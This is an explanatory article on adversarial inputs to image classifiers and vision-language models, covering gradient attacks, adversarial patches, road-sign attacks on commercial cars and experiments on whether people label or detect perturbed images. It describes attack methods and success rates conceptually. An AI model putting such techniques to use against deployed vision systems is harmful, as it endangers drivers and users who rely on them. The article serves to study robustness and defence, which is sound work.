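# Whether humans can spot adversarial inputs that fool machine classifiers

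## What is an adversarial input, and what would it mean for a person to spot one?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter has two classes, wanted and unwanted. An image classifier may have a thousand, usually those of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used as the field's standard test. An adversarial input is an image, text or sound that someone has chosen or altered so that a classifier gets it wrong. By 2004, spammers were already padding their mail with innocent words to get it past filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made hard-to-see changes to photographs and got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label a whole set of them "ostrich".

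A person who looks at those photographs does not see an ostrich. The argument that a human reviewer is therefore a safeguard combines two claims, that altered pictures which fool models do not mislead people, and that a person who checks the inputs will therefore stop the attack. The second claim could be false even if the first were always true.

Much of the early evidence on perception came from researchers looking at the images themselves. In a footnote to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) remarked that people could read their altered digits "without difficulty", but they did not discuss the point further. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) wrote that such images were then understood to have no effect on human vision, but that nobody had yet investigated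 the matter thoroughly.

### How many tiny changes add up

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers. At a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, the list has 150,528 entries, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The simplest kind of classifier, a linear one, multiplies every entry by a fixed weight and adds up the products. It outputs one class if the total, called the score, is above zero and the other if it is below. Training means finding weights that give the right answers on known examples.

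Suppose that every weight has size 0.001, some positive and some negative. Changing one entry by one level, say from 130 to 131, shifts the score by only 0.001. But an attacker who knows the weights can lower every entry with a positive weight and raise every entry with a negative one, so that all 150,528 shifts reduce the score. Together they reduce it by 150,528 × 0.001, or about 150. If a coin toss decides the direction for each entry instead, the shifts mostly cancel. A sum of random steps typically grows only with the square root of their number, so the score typically moves by 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.4. Both methods change every entry by one level, but the attacker's moves the score nearly 400 times as far. An image with a score of 50 would cross to the wrong side of zero after the attacker had changed about a third of its entries by one level.

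In the general form given by Goodfellow and colleagues, an attacker who may change each of n entries by at most ε can move the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. The effect grows with n even though the limit on each entry stays the same. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, uses the same argument to calculate the change that turns a score into its exact opposite. Each entry has to move by twice the score divided by the summed size of the weights, which is two thirds of a level for the score of 50 above.

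Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of them. When they made each pixel lighter or darker by a quarter of the brightness range, whichever pushed the classifier toward the wrong answer, it misclassified 99%. That is a large change, but the images have only 784 pixels, so an attacker must change each one more than in a larger image.

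Modern image classifiers are deep networks, with many layers of such sums and a nonlinear function between layers. They have no single list of weights that gives the harmful direction, but an attacker can still compute it. The calculation used to train a network also shows whether raising each pixel value in a given image would increase or decrease the network's error. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, changes every value by ε in the direction that increases the error. One step of about one level made GoogLeNet, a strong network from 2014, classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon.

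The direction of a perturbation matters for these networks, as it does in the linear case. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial noise about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to 0%. They also found that an input made to fool one network often fools another, which is called transfer. Across pairs of their digit classifiers, the second network's error rate on images made to fool the first ranged from 2% to 87%. An attacker can therefore use a public model to make inputs aimed at a private one.

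The linear explanation is useful for intuition but probably doesn't fully account for adversarial inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks respond along a straight line from an image towards its adversarial version, and found their behaviour less linear there than along a random line, the opposite of what the linear explanation requires. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes two rival explanations. One, which goes back to Szegedy and colleagues, is that adversarial inputs lie in rare pockets that ordinary images almost never reach. The other is that classifiers rely on features that do predict the class but that a slight change can overturn. If the second is right and the perturbation carries real traces of the wrong class, people might pick up a little of them too.

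### Kinds of adversarial input

The panda image contains a perturbation, a change that the attacker adds to an original input. The attacker may change any one pixel value by at most ε, the perturbation budget, on a scale of 0 to 255. (Papers often write ε = 8/255 where this text has ε = 8.) A change within the budget can still be visible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) found that the visual difference at ε = 8 is comparable to that from trimming two pixels from the edge of a picture and resizing it, and that a close look reveals the change in a minority of images.

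Other attackers don't try to hide their changes. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, printed a garish sticker and laid it on a table near a banana. The classifier's answer went from "banana", with 97% confidence, to "toaster", with 99%. They had optimised the patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, so it works in scenes they have never seen.

A fooling image has no original. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made such images by artificial evolution. In each round, they kept the pictures that raised AlexNet's confidence in some class and mutated them further. The results were static and wavy stripes that mean nothing to a person, but the network assigned them to familiar classes with over 99% confidence. Pure static was harder to evolve and reached that confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes.

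Informally, an unrestricted adversarial input is one in which the attacker alters content such as colour, texture or background, with no limit on how much any pixel changes. For example, an attacker could put a cow on a beach to fool a classifier that relies on green pasture to recognise cows. A more practical example is DiffSign, an attack from *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) that uses a text-to-image program to generate a road sign's appearance. When commercial cars drove past these signs, their displays showed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign in 97% of runs.

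An adversarial input can also be an unaltered photograph. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded ordinary photographs and kept those that a standard classifier got wrong. Of 81,413 pictures of dragonflies, 8,925 passed this filter, and the team picked 80 of those by hand. A different classifier, not used in the selection, scored about 2% on the finished set of 7,500 photographs. A swimming alligator was classified as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, depending on the frame. The team estimated human accuracy at roughly 90%, but that estimate is for its own graduate students, who had memorised the classes in order to build the set.

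Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial input as one meant to cause a mistake, which is a departure from the right answer, whether a person or a machine makes it. Contrary to two common misunderstandings, the input need not be invisible, and people and machines need not disagree about it. Whether a number is prime, for example, has a right answer, but a hurried person is an unreliable judge of it. Either misunderstanding, if taken as the definition, would rule out in advance any adversarial input that works on a person. The right answer is harder to establish for photographs, because a perturbed picture is no longer quite a picture of anything. Elsayed and colleagues use the label that people give the clean original, assuming that a small change doesn't alter the true class.

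### Machines are still brittle

Better models have not removed the problem, so a human safeguard is still of interest. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four of the more robust ImageNet classifiers. All four are adversarially trained, meaning their builders trained them on perturbed images so that small perturbations would change their answers less often. The table shows their accuracy on the same 1,000 photographs, first clean and then under AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks, at ε = 4.

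| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Even Swin-L, the best of them, misclassifies more than a fifth of the photographs it would otherwise get right, although the attack is limited to changes of a size it was trained to withstand. Without such training, size does not help. In *Dithering Defense* (2026), every attack reduced the image-retrieval scores of three undefended networks from one family, the largest with 300 million parameters, to under 1.6%.

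Large models that answer questions about pictures in plain language have the same weakness. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked LLaVA, an openly available one. At ε = 4, the share of questions it answered correctly fell from a little over half to about one in seven. A version with a hardened image component did much better, though a stronger attack at ε = 8 still halved its score. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, got closed commercial models from three leading companies to describe subtly altered images as something else in up to 97% of attempts. Changing an image's content can also fool models. The audit in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found the steepest losses on images made with adversarial wording, and models hardened against one sort of change often failed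 against another.

Adversarial inputs have a more mixed record outside the laboratory, and road signs are the clearest example. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier they had trained labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on four commercial car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, although some functions failed every time.

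Part of the reason is that many cars, once they have recognised a sign, remember it until they have passed it. An attacker hiding a stop sign must therefore fool the car throughout its approach, while a false sign has to fool it only once. That may be why DiffSign, which makes a false sign appear, did so well on commercial cars. The low overall rate that Wang and colleagues found is therefore more reassuring about those hiding attacks than about attacks on road signs in general.

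### Labelling, detecting, predicting

For a person looking at the stickered stop sign, "spotting" the adversarial input could mean any of three things. Labelling is giving the input its correct class, whether or not the person notices any change. Detecting is noticing that someone has altered the input. Predicting is anticipating that the machine will err, or which wrong class it will choose.

A driver who reads a stop sign at dusk and brakes, without noticing the stickers on it or wondering how the car's camera system will classify it, has only labelled the sign. An inspector shown a close-up of one corner can see stickers on red metal, and so detect the tampering, without being able to label the sign. An engineer who knows that the classifier does badly in dappled light might mistake the stickers for the shadows of leaves and still predict an error, but for the wrong reason and without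 detecting the tampering.

A pedestrian who sees the stickers and takes them for vandalism is a harder case. By the definition above, the pedestrian has detected the change, but will not report it. Eykholt and colleagues shaped the stickers like graffiti so that they would "hide in the human psyche". Brown and colleagues similarly expected that people might notice their patch and take it for art. Both are plausible guesses about passers-by, and they suggest that detection helps a safeguard only when the person also sees a reason to act.

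The abilities protect a system in different ways. Labelling protects it if the person's answer replaces the machine's, but then a person has to look at every input and the machine saves no work. Brown and colleagues point out that many systems run without any such check. Detection lets a person remove suspicious inputs, and prediction lets them know which of the machine's answers to doubt.

Not every kind of input involves all three. A natural adversarial example is an unaltered photograph, so there is no manipulation to detect. A fooling image has no right class, and the best response is "none of these", which a classifier with a fixed list cannot output. A person may still be able to predict the classifier's answer to a fooling image, since Nguyen and colleagues observed that viewers who know the answer can often begin to see the reason for it, as with a "baseball" that has red stitching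 on a white background.

Experimenters usually measure these abilities by forced choice, a task in which people must pick one of the given options. To test labelling, they may show a picture and ask people to press one of two keys, for cat or dog. To test detection, they can show an original beside its altered copy and ask which is which. To test prediction, they can offer two labels and ask which one the machine gave. A percentage score means little unless it is compared with the chance level, the score expected from blind guessing. The chance level is 50% with two options, 25% with four, and 0.1% with all the ImageNet classes.

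Forced choice picks up faint effects because people must answer even when they feel they are guessing. It can also make those effects seem more meaningful than they are. Someone who plainly sees an aeroplane, but has only the keys for cat and dog, will press one of them. A lean towards "dog" then shows that something in the picture tipped the choice, not that the person saw a dog. Elsayed and colleagues built one of their conditions this way, with no correct answer available.

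Whether a score shows a real effect also depends on the number of answers. In a two-choice task, 100 independent guesses will often score five percentage points above or below 50%, so a score of 54% could easily be chance. With 10,000 answers, the typical deviation shrinks to half a point, and 54% is almost certainly a real effect, although a reviewer at that level still gets 46 out of every 100 answers wrong.

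## Do the small changes that fool machines alter what people see?

Experiments mostly show that people still label a slightly perturbed image correctly, but that the perturbation has some influence on them. In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues repeated the standard view that small perturbations leave an image "perceptually unchanged to human observers". This could mean only that people still label the image correctly, or it could mean that the perturbation has no influence on them at all, which the experiments contradict.

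In an early check, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, attacked a handwritten-digit classifier by turning a few pixels up to full intensity rather than changing every pixel slightly. Successful attacks altered 32 of the 784 pixels on average, and 97.1% of attempts made the classifier output the wrong digit that the attacker had chosen. Because the budget ε is a poor measure of such an attack, the team measured the share of pixels altered.

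They then asked 349 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whether each sample was a digit and, if so, which one. People labelled 95.3% of the unaltered samples correctly. With up to a seventh of the pixels altered, which covers nearly all the successful attacks, they still got 90% right. Beyond that point their accuracy fell to 71%. (The three groups in the study add up to 461, so some people presumably took part more than once.)

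Papernot and colleagues concluded that people "cannot perceive the perturbation", but they asked people only to label the digits, not to detect changes. The labelling error rate still rose from about 5% to 10%. The published figures do not show whether people mistook the samples for the attacker's target digit or whether the specks just made the samples harder to read. Later experimenters had to design their studies to account for that ambiguity.

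### A glimpse of a perturbed picture

An attacker needs the target system's weights to compute a perturbation directly, and these aren't available for a human brain. Elsayed and colleagues relied on transfer instead. A perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen, and they treated the human viewer as that unseen network.

The team designed each perturbation to fool ten ImageNet classifiers at once. They added a "retinal layer" in front of each classifier, which blurs a picture increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does when it looks at the centre. They set the amount of blur from measurements of macaque vision and the viewer's distance to the screen. This kept the attack from relying on fine detail that a person could not see. The program then changed the pixel values in small steps to push the classifiers towards the wrong class, keeping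 each value within 32 levels of the original. In the main condition, the team kept only pictures that fooled all ten classifiers. The attacks also fooled two other classifiers, which were not used to make them, between 57% and 89% of the time.

An ε of 32 allows each pixel to change by up to an eighth of the brightness range, several times the limit in most work on machines. Viewers could see the perturbation on the screen. The team chose this value to give the perturbation a good chance of fooling people as well as machines, but judged it too small to change what the picture showed.

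Thirty-eight people took part. Each session used pictures from one pair of classes, either cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. A cross appeared in the middle of the screen, followed by a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Ten random high-contrast patterns, shown for 20 milliseconds each, then masked the picture. Participants pressed one of two keys to say which class they had seen. The team had removed pictures with large lawns because almost all of them showed dogs, so people could have answered from the colour alone.

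The study showed each picture only briefly for two reasons. People with plenty of time label nearly every cat and dog correctly, which leaves no room to measure a small effect, but at 63 milliseconds they make mistakes even on unaltered pictures. A short exposure also limits how much later stages of the visual system can send signals back to earlier ones. The classifiers in the study have no such feedback, so human vision should resemble them more closely under these conditions.

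If people make more mistakes on perturbed pictures than on clean ones, the reason may be that any speckle of that strength makes a briefly seen picture harder to read. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues added a control condition in which they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped perturbation has the same strength and texture, but it no longer lines up with the animal underneath. It changed the answers of the two outside classifiers on at most 1.5% of pictures. If people do worse with the unflipped version, the cause must be how the perturbation fits the picture.

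Even that comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that an upright perturbation might hide a dog's muzzle without adding anything cat-like. A person who can't make out a dog may then press "cat" because it is the only other key. The team addressed this with a condition they called "false", in which neither answer was correct. For instance, they perturbed an aeroplane towards either "cat" or "dog", with a slightly larger ε of 40. Hiding the aeroplane gave people no reason to prefer one key to the other, so only the content of the perturbation could lead them to favour one.

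In all three groups of pictures, people chose the targeted class more often than chance (50%). The bias was largest for spiders and snakes and smallest for vegetables. The bias was clear in quick answers but not statistically significant in slow ones.

When the right answer was available, people also made more errors with upright perturbations than with flipped ones. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes. It did not hold for everyone. Accuracy was lower with the upright version in 61 of 91 cases, counting each person once for each group of pictures they saw. Chance alone would give about half.

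*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by an overlapping team, puts the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. Its Experiment 1 is the earlier experiment reported again rather than a replication, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence. The participant numbers match group by group, and according to a note on the data, the study first appeared in 2018.

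Elsayed and colleagues wrote that their pictures generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked, but they had little data on this. They invited readers to inspect the pictures, and 13 people answered their emailed survey about one picture of a spider, which hurried viewers had often taken for a snake.

They offered two explanations for why time seems to make a difference. Feedback within the brain may make people more robust when they have time to look, which is close to the conjecture that no adversarial examples exist for people. Or people with more time may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that nobody can yet compute, because the networks used to make them lack that feedback. The failure of attacks built on such networks doesn't show which explanation is right.

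The team also relied on unhurried viewers to confirm that the perturbations had not changed the true class. Unhurried people as a group cannot be wrong by that standard, and the team acknowledged that anyone who tries to fool them will need a better source of truth than human labels.

### Looking for as long as you like

Veerabadran and colleagues asked fifty people recruited online to label pictures of cats and dogs at ε = 32 with no time limit. They got 13.5% wrong with the upright perturbation and 8.9% wrong with the control. The difference therefore persisted without a time limit, and at 4.6 points it was within the range from the timed experiment.

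The researchers were wary of this result. A perturbation that large may hide the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped version falls on less important areas. Error rates alone can't show whether people made mistakes because a dog looked a little like a cat or because its muzzle was hard to see. The high error rate in the control condition also suggests that the noise or inattention alone caused many mistakes.

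Their next three experiments used smaller perturbations, with a budget of 2, 4, 8 or 16, the range that researchers use against machines. They also removed the time limit, so the pictures stayed on the screen until the person chose. Each person saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph side by side and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Because both versions came from the same original, its true class could not favour either of them.

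Each experiment had between 389 and 396 participants, all online and in North America. Each person answered 96 real questions and 8 with an obvious answer, such as a choice between unaltered pictures of a dog and a cat. The software ended the session of anyone who failed these checks. For each experiment, the table gives the design with an example, the 95% confidence interval for how far the share of choices in the machine's direction exceeded 50%, and the weakness the authors saw.

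| Experiment | The two versions | Bias | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat perturbed to look more like a cat to the machine, and the same cat perturbed to look less like one | 3 to 5 points | One version may just be sharper |
| 3 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points | One version may look more distorted |
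| 4 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette perturbed towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points | The question is strange, and people may interpret it differently |

Experiment 4 is the most convincing of the three. People saw the same pair under both questions, "more cat-like?" in some blocks and "more truck-like?" in others, and their choices shifted with the question. Someone who always picked the sharper picture, or always the more distorted one, would have made the same choice both times and shown no bias overall. For Experiment 3, a separate check showed that the perturbed version did look more distorted than its mirrored partner, but that this did not explain people's choices.

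The bias grew with ε and was already present at ε = 2, where people in Experiment 4 agreed with the machine on 52% of trials. If the four values of ε were used equally often, that figure comes from about 9,000 answers, so chance is unlikely to explain even a two-point difference from 50%. The bias appeared in each of the twelve combinations of experiment and target class, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the data. It also does not seem to have been caused by a few unusual images.

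A classifier that wasn't used to make the perturbations chose the targeted version 85.3% of the time under the same conditions. The perturbations moved its choices 35 percentage points from chance, and moved people's choices two points in the same direction. This small effect on people fits the explanation that a perturbation contains slight but real traces of the wrong class.

### How people can lean towards "cat" and still see a vase

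People still generally recognise what the altered pictures show. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed single perturbed pictures and asked for a label, people made relatively few errors, even at ε = 16. In a plain-language account of the work, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) added that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily between the two versions, though they could still see that both showed, for example, a vase of flowers.

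A calculation with invented numbers shows how both results can be true. Suppose a picture of a vase gives the viewer 5 units of evidence for "vase" and none for "cat", and each reading varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A perturbation adds 0.07 units of evidence for "cat". A viewer asked to name the picture will be wrong only if the random variation cancels a lead of about 5 units, which happens roughly 2 times in 10,000 without the perturbation and 2.5 times with it. An experiment of ordinary size would not detect that difference.

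Suppose a viewer sees the perturbed vase beside a version without the extra 0.07 units and has to choose the more cat-like picture. The strong evidence for "vase" is the same in both, so the choice depends only on the two "cat" readings. These differ by 0.07 units on average, and the gap between them fluctuates by about 1.4. The viewer will therefore pick the perturbed picture 52% of the time.

The pair test is so sensitive because it removes the overwhelming evidence for what the picture really shows, which is the only thing that protects people in ordinary viewing. The test is useful for finding out whether any influence exists, but it is a poor guide to how often someone will be fooled, because a person who checks a classifier's inputs normally sees one picture and asks what it is.

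The same arithmetic suggests why a short exposure matters. If a masked glimpse leaves the right class with a lead of only 1 unit, people will mislabel 24% of clean pictures. A stronger perturbation that takes 0.2 units off this lead will raise the figure to 29%, an increase like the one that Elsayed and colleagues observed. With the full lead of 5 units, the same perturbation would add one or two errors in 10,000. On this account hurried people need not be any more sensitive to the perturbation. They just have less of everything else to go on. (The brain's feedback could still be what builds up the lead over time, so this is compatible with the first of the explanations that Elsayed and colleagues gave.)

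Both teams worried about influence on a large scale. Elsayed and colleagues imagined someone altering a politician's photograph to make the face seem more or less trustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues noted that a weak effect on each person can still be reliable across a population. But they tested only physical categories such as cats and bottles, and left open whether an attack can target something like trustworthiness. A two-point shift when viewers are forced to choose between near-identical pictures also falls far short of changing their opinion of a single photograph.

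### Perturbed pictures in a brain scanner

Brain imaging is another way to look for effects that don't change how people label a picture. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, scanned 14 people while they looked at 48 pictures of human faces, animal faces, natural objects and artificial objects. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, nearly five times as long as in the study of glimpses. People saw each picture unaltered, altered by each of two kinds of attack that made a classifier answer "gibbon", and with random noise added. They pressed a button whenever two pictures in a row both showed something animate or both showed something inanimate.

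People were right 97.5% of the time on clean pictures, 97.7% and 96.6% under the two attacks, and 99.2% with random noise. Neither these differences nor those in response time were statistically significant. The highest score came with random noise, which gives an idea of how much the figures vary by chance.

The task was easy, however, because the perturbation would have had to make a vase look alive to change someone's answer. Han and colleagues also built their perturbations against a single network and did nothing to help them transfer to people. The variation between the 14 participants would have hidden an effect of a point or two. The study's result is good evidence that perturbed pictures don't cause large errors after a third of a second, but it provides little evidence for or against a bias as small as the one Veerabadran and colleagues measured.

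Han and colleagues also used the scans to measure how much the response in each region of the visual system differed between every two of the 48 pictures, and compared this pattern of differences with the one inside the network. In several regions, the brain's pattern for attacked pictures resembled the network's pattern for clean pictures, but the brain's patterns for clean pictures and for random noise did not. The researchers suggested that early visual areas may register adversarial noise differently and that later stages correct for it before the person becomes aware of anything. That is possible, but measurement noise in the scans is a likely explanation, because one would expect the clean pictures to show the resemblance first, and they did not.

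*Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2021) compared brain responses to 40 slightly perturbed photographs and their originals in only three people, one of them an author. In nearly every visual area examined, the response patterns for the perturbed photographs stayed close to those for the originals, and much closer than the patterns for fooling images did. This agrees with what people report seeing. The team chose to make its perturbations by crude trial and error because the more efficient method produced changes so small that, in the team's view, people would in effect have seen the same picture twice.

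### Shapes, edges and some exceptions

Some perturbations influence people more than others. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their attacks tended to break up object edges, strengthen other edges, alter textures and use dark areas, where a small change in pixel values is easier to see. They did not test this observation.

Veerabadran and colleagues then compared two kinds of network. A convolutional network passes small filters over a picture and builds up from local patterns. A self-attention network cuts the picture into patches and relates every patch to every other, which seems to make it rely more on overall shape. They trained both kinds on the same data to nearly the same accuracy. On a test of whether a classifier goes by shape or texture, the self-attention model scored 46.9% for shape and the convolutional one 41.7%. People rely heavily on shape, so perturbations from the self-attention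 model might affect them more.

In separate trials that followed the design of Experiment 4, people agreed with the convolutional model 51.5% of the time and with the self-attention model 52.5%, with no clear difference between the two. A further experiment showed 396 people two versions of a photograph, one perturbed with each model towards the same wrong class at ε = 16, and asked which looked more like that class. People preferred the self-attention version by 10 to 13 points, a much larger effect than in any of the earlier experiments.

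Perturbations from the self-attention model also followed the outlines in the original photograph more closely, and people tended to prefer whichever version had the stronger edges. That correlation was only 0.16, so edges explain little of the difference between pairs. The preference is also harder to interpret because both versions aimed at the same class, so the authors could not reverse the question as they had in Experiment 4. A perturbation with crisp lines may look more like a cat, or it may just look more like any object than shapeless speckle does. The authors did rule out differences in brightness and contrast.

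If people respond to shape rather than speckle, perturbations made against classifiers that ignore speckle should be the most likely to mislead them. Fort (2025) gives an anecdotal example in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. He attacked a hardened classifier at ε = 8 and showed a lecture audience two of the images that fooled it, with a short list of classes to choose from. Most of the audience mistook a perturbed house for a road and a perturbed sea for a mountain, as the classifier had.

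*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) provides a fuller measurement. Its team attacked a very robust adversarially trained model on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel images, also at ε = 8. The model misclassified 2,629 of them. Three members of the team then labelled those 2,629 pictures, first perturbed and then clean, and were on average 25% less accurate on the perturbed versions. The team was not trying to change human perception, but other researchers have since done so deliberately, with stronger effects.

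The team classed 727 of the pictures as invalid, meaning that the right class was no longer properly visible. In 39% of those, most human labellers made the same wrong choice as the model. The assumption that a change within the budget doesn't alter the true class seems to be false for these few hundred thumbnails, and it is hard to say that the model made a mistake.

It is uncertain how far this extends to larger pictures, because a thumbnail has so little detail that changing each pixel by eight levels can alter much of it. The labellers may also have done better on the clean versions partly because they had already seen the perturbed ones. The 2,629 pictures were also the hardest of the 10,000. If people labelled all the others correctly, as the team assumed they would, their accuracy over the whole set would be about 90%, compared with 74% for the model. Even among the pictures the model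 got wrong every time, the three labellers were right on nearly two thirds.

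## Can people notice that an image has been tampered with?

A test of whether people can detect altered pictures must include unaltered ones. Otherwise, someone could get a perfect score by calling every picture altered. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, the share of unaltered pictures that a person wrongly reports as altered.

Whether people notice a perturbation depends heavily on its maximum allowed size (ε). Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people photographs of birds, one at a time, and asked whether each photograph was perturbed. Each person judged ten photographs in five versions, one clean and the others with ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8. They almost always missed the faintest changes but noticed most of those at ε = 4 and over 80% at ε = 8.

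Several features of the design made the task easier. People saw examples of a strong and a faint perturbation beforehand, and each bird appeared five times, so they could compare versions from memory. Four in five pictures were altered, which made "perturbed" a good guess. The paper discusses the 80% without comparing it with the false alarm rate, which appears only in a chart.

An attacker can fool an ordinary classifier with a perturbation much smaller than ε = 8. In the same study, attacks at ε = 1 reduced a standard network's accuracy on the birds from 73.7% to 0.15%. An adversarially trained version was much less accurate on unaltered images, at 34.6%, but it scored 27.8% at ε = 1 and fell below 5% only at ε = 8. Hardening a classifier against small perturbations can therefore also help human reviewers, because it pushes attackers towards changes that people can see.

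### What counts as invisible

An attacker who alters colour or texture has no pixel budget to point to, so any claim that people won't notice has to rest on tests with people. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, made this part of their definition of an unrestricted adversarial input. They start from a photograph that has exactly one correct label, which the model gets right. The attacker then transforms it in some way that no limit on pixel changes describes. The result qualifies if it meets three conditions:

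1. People would still most often give it the original label.
2. The model gives it a different label.
3. When people rate how modified images look, its average rating differs from the average for original photographs by no more than a chosen tolerance, Δ.

The third condition makes this definition stricter than the informal sense of the term. The standard for an altered image is the kind of photograph the attacker started from, not an ideal photograph. Many ImageNet pictures are blurry or badly lit, and an altered picture may have the same faults.

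Finding no statistically significant difference between the ratings of real and altered images is not enough to show that an attack meets the third condition, because the smaller the study, the more likely it is to miss a real difference and make a visible attack look invisible. Suppose people call 30% of real photographs altered and 45% of attacked ones. With only 20 answers of each kind, chance typically moves the measured difference by about 15 points, as much as the true difference, so most such studies would find nothing significant.

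In *Illusory Attacks* (2022), ten people watched video sequences and marked the ones that looked false. They marked 34.2% of the unaltered sequences and 32.4% of those altered by the paper's attack, which was not a significant difference. But the published uncertainty on the first figure alone is 11.4 points, so the attack could have made the videos noticeably more suspicious without the test detecting it.

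An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that there is a meaningful difference unless the data rule it out in both directions. The researcher first decides which differences are too small to matter. Fazlija and colleagues set this limit at 0.2 points either way on a five-point scale. At the usual 5% level, the result passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.2 and +0.2. A measured difference of 0.05 would pass with an interval from −0.05 to 0.15, but not with an interval from −0.4 to 0.5, which testing only a handful of people can produce.

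The researchers based the margin on their first three experiments. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each experiment and measured how much the average rating of real photographs varied between groups. The widest range was 0.75 to 1.11, slightly less than 0.2 on either side of the overall average. The margin therefore reflects ordinary variation between groups of viewers, and a security team might have reason to choose a different margin.

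### Six attacks and 346 viewers

Fazlija and colleagues applied this test to six published attacks. Three change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, while cAdv and NCF recolour parts of it. The other three, DA, AdvPP and ACA, redraw the picture with a diffusion model, the kind of program behind many image generators. Each attack had to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifier.

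The team started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs and used only the altered versions that fooled the model. It recruited 346 people online, between 50 and 74 for each attack. Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, shown one at a time in random order, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

| Attack | Success against the model | Mean rating of altered images | Mean rating of real images |
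|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DA | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

All six attacks failed the imperceptibility test by a wide margin. Even for AdvPP, real images scored 1.1 points higher than altered ones, more than five times the permitted difference. For NCF, the gap was 2.7 points. A seventh attack, tested on another 50 people, also failed. Its images scored −0.52, similar to AdvPP's, but it fooled the model on only 3.6% of attempts.

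NCF fooled the model most often, but it tends to spread strong, unrealistic colours across the whole image, which people easily noticed. AdvPP sharpens edges slightly and distorts the background. About eight in 100 photographs altered with AdvPP would fool the model, and people would on average rate those eight between "unsure" and "probably modified".

Figures from Fazlija and colleagues suggest a trade-off between fooling the model and escaping notice, although they write that the two do not correlate. Six of the seven attacks rank in nearly the same order by success as by how modified their images look (rank correlation 0.83), and the seventh fits the pattern. Seven attacks are too few to establish a rule, though, and there are exceptions. For example, ACA fooled the model three times as often as SemAdv, but its images looked only slightly more modified.

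The averages only put limits on the share of altered images that people caught. Because the scale stops at −2, a mean of −1.69 for NCF images requires at least 84% of their ratings to be negative. For AdvPP, with a mean of −0.52, the share could be anywhere from 26% to 84%. Across all six experiments, the published means and standard deviations imply that people gave negative ratings to between 69% and 90% of altered images and between 9% and 31% of real ones. People therefore did far better than chance overall, but they also mistook a fair number of real images for altered ones.

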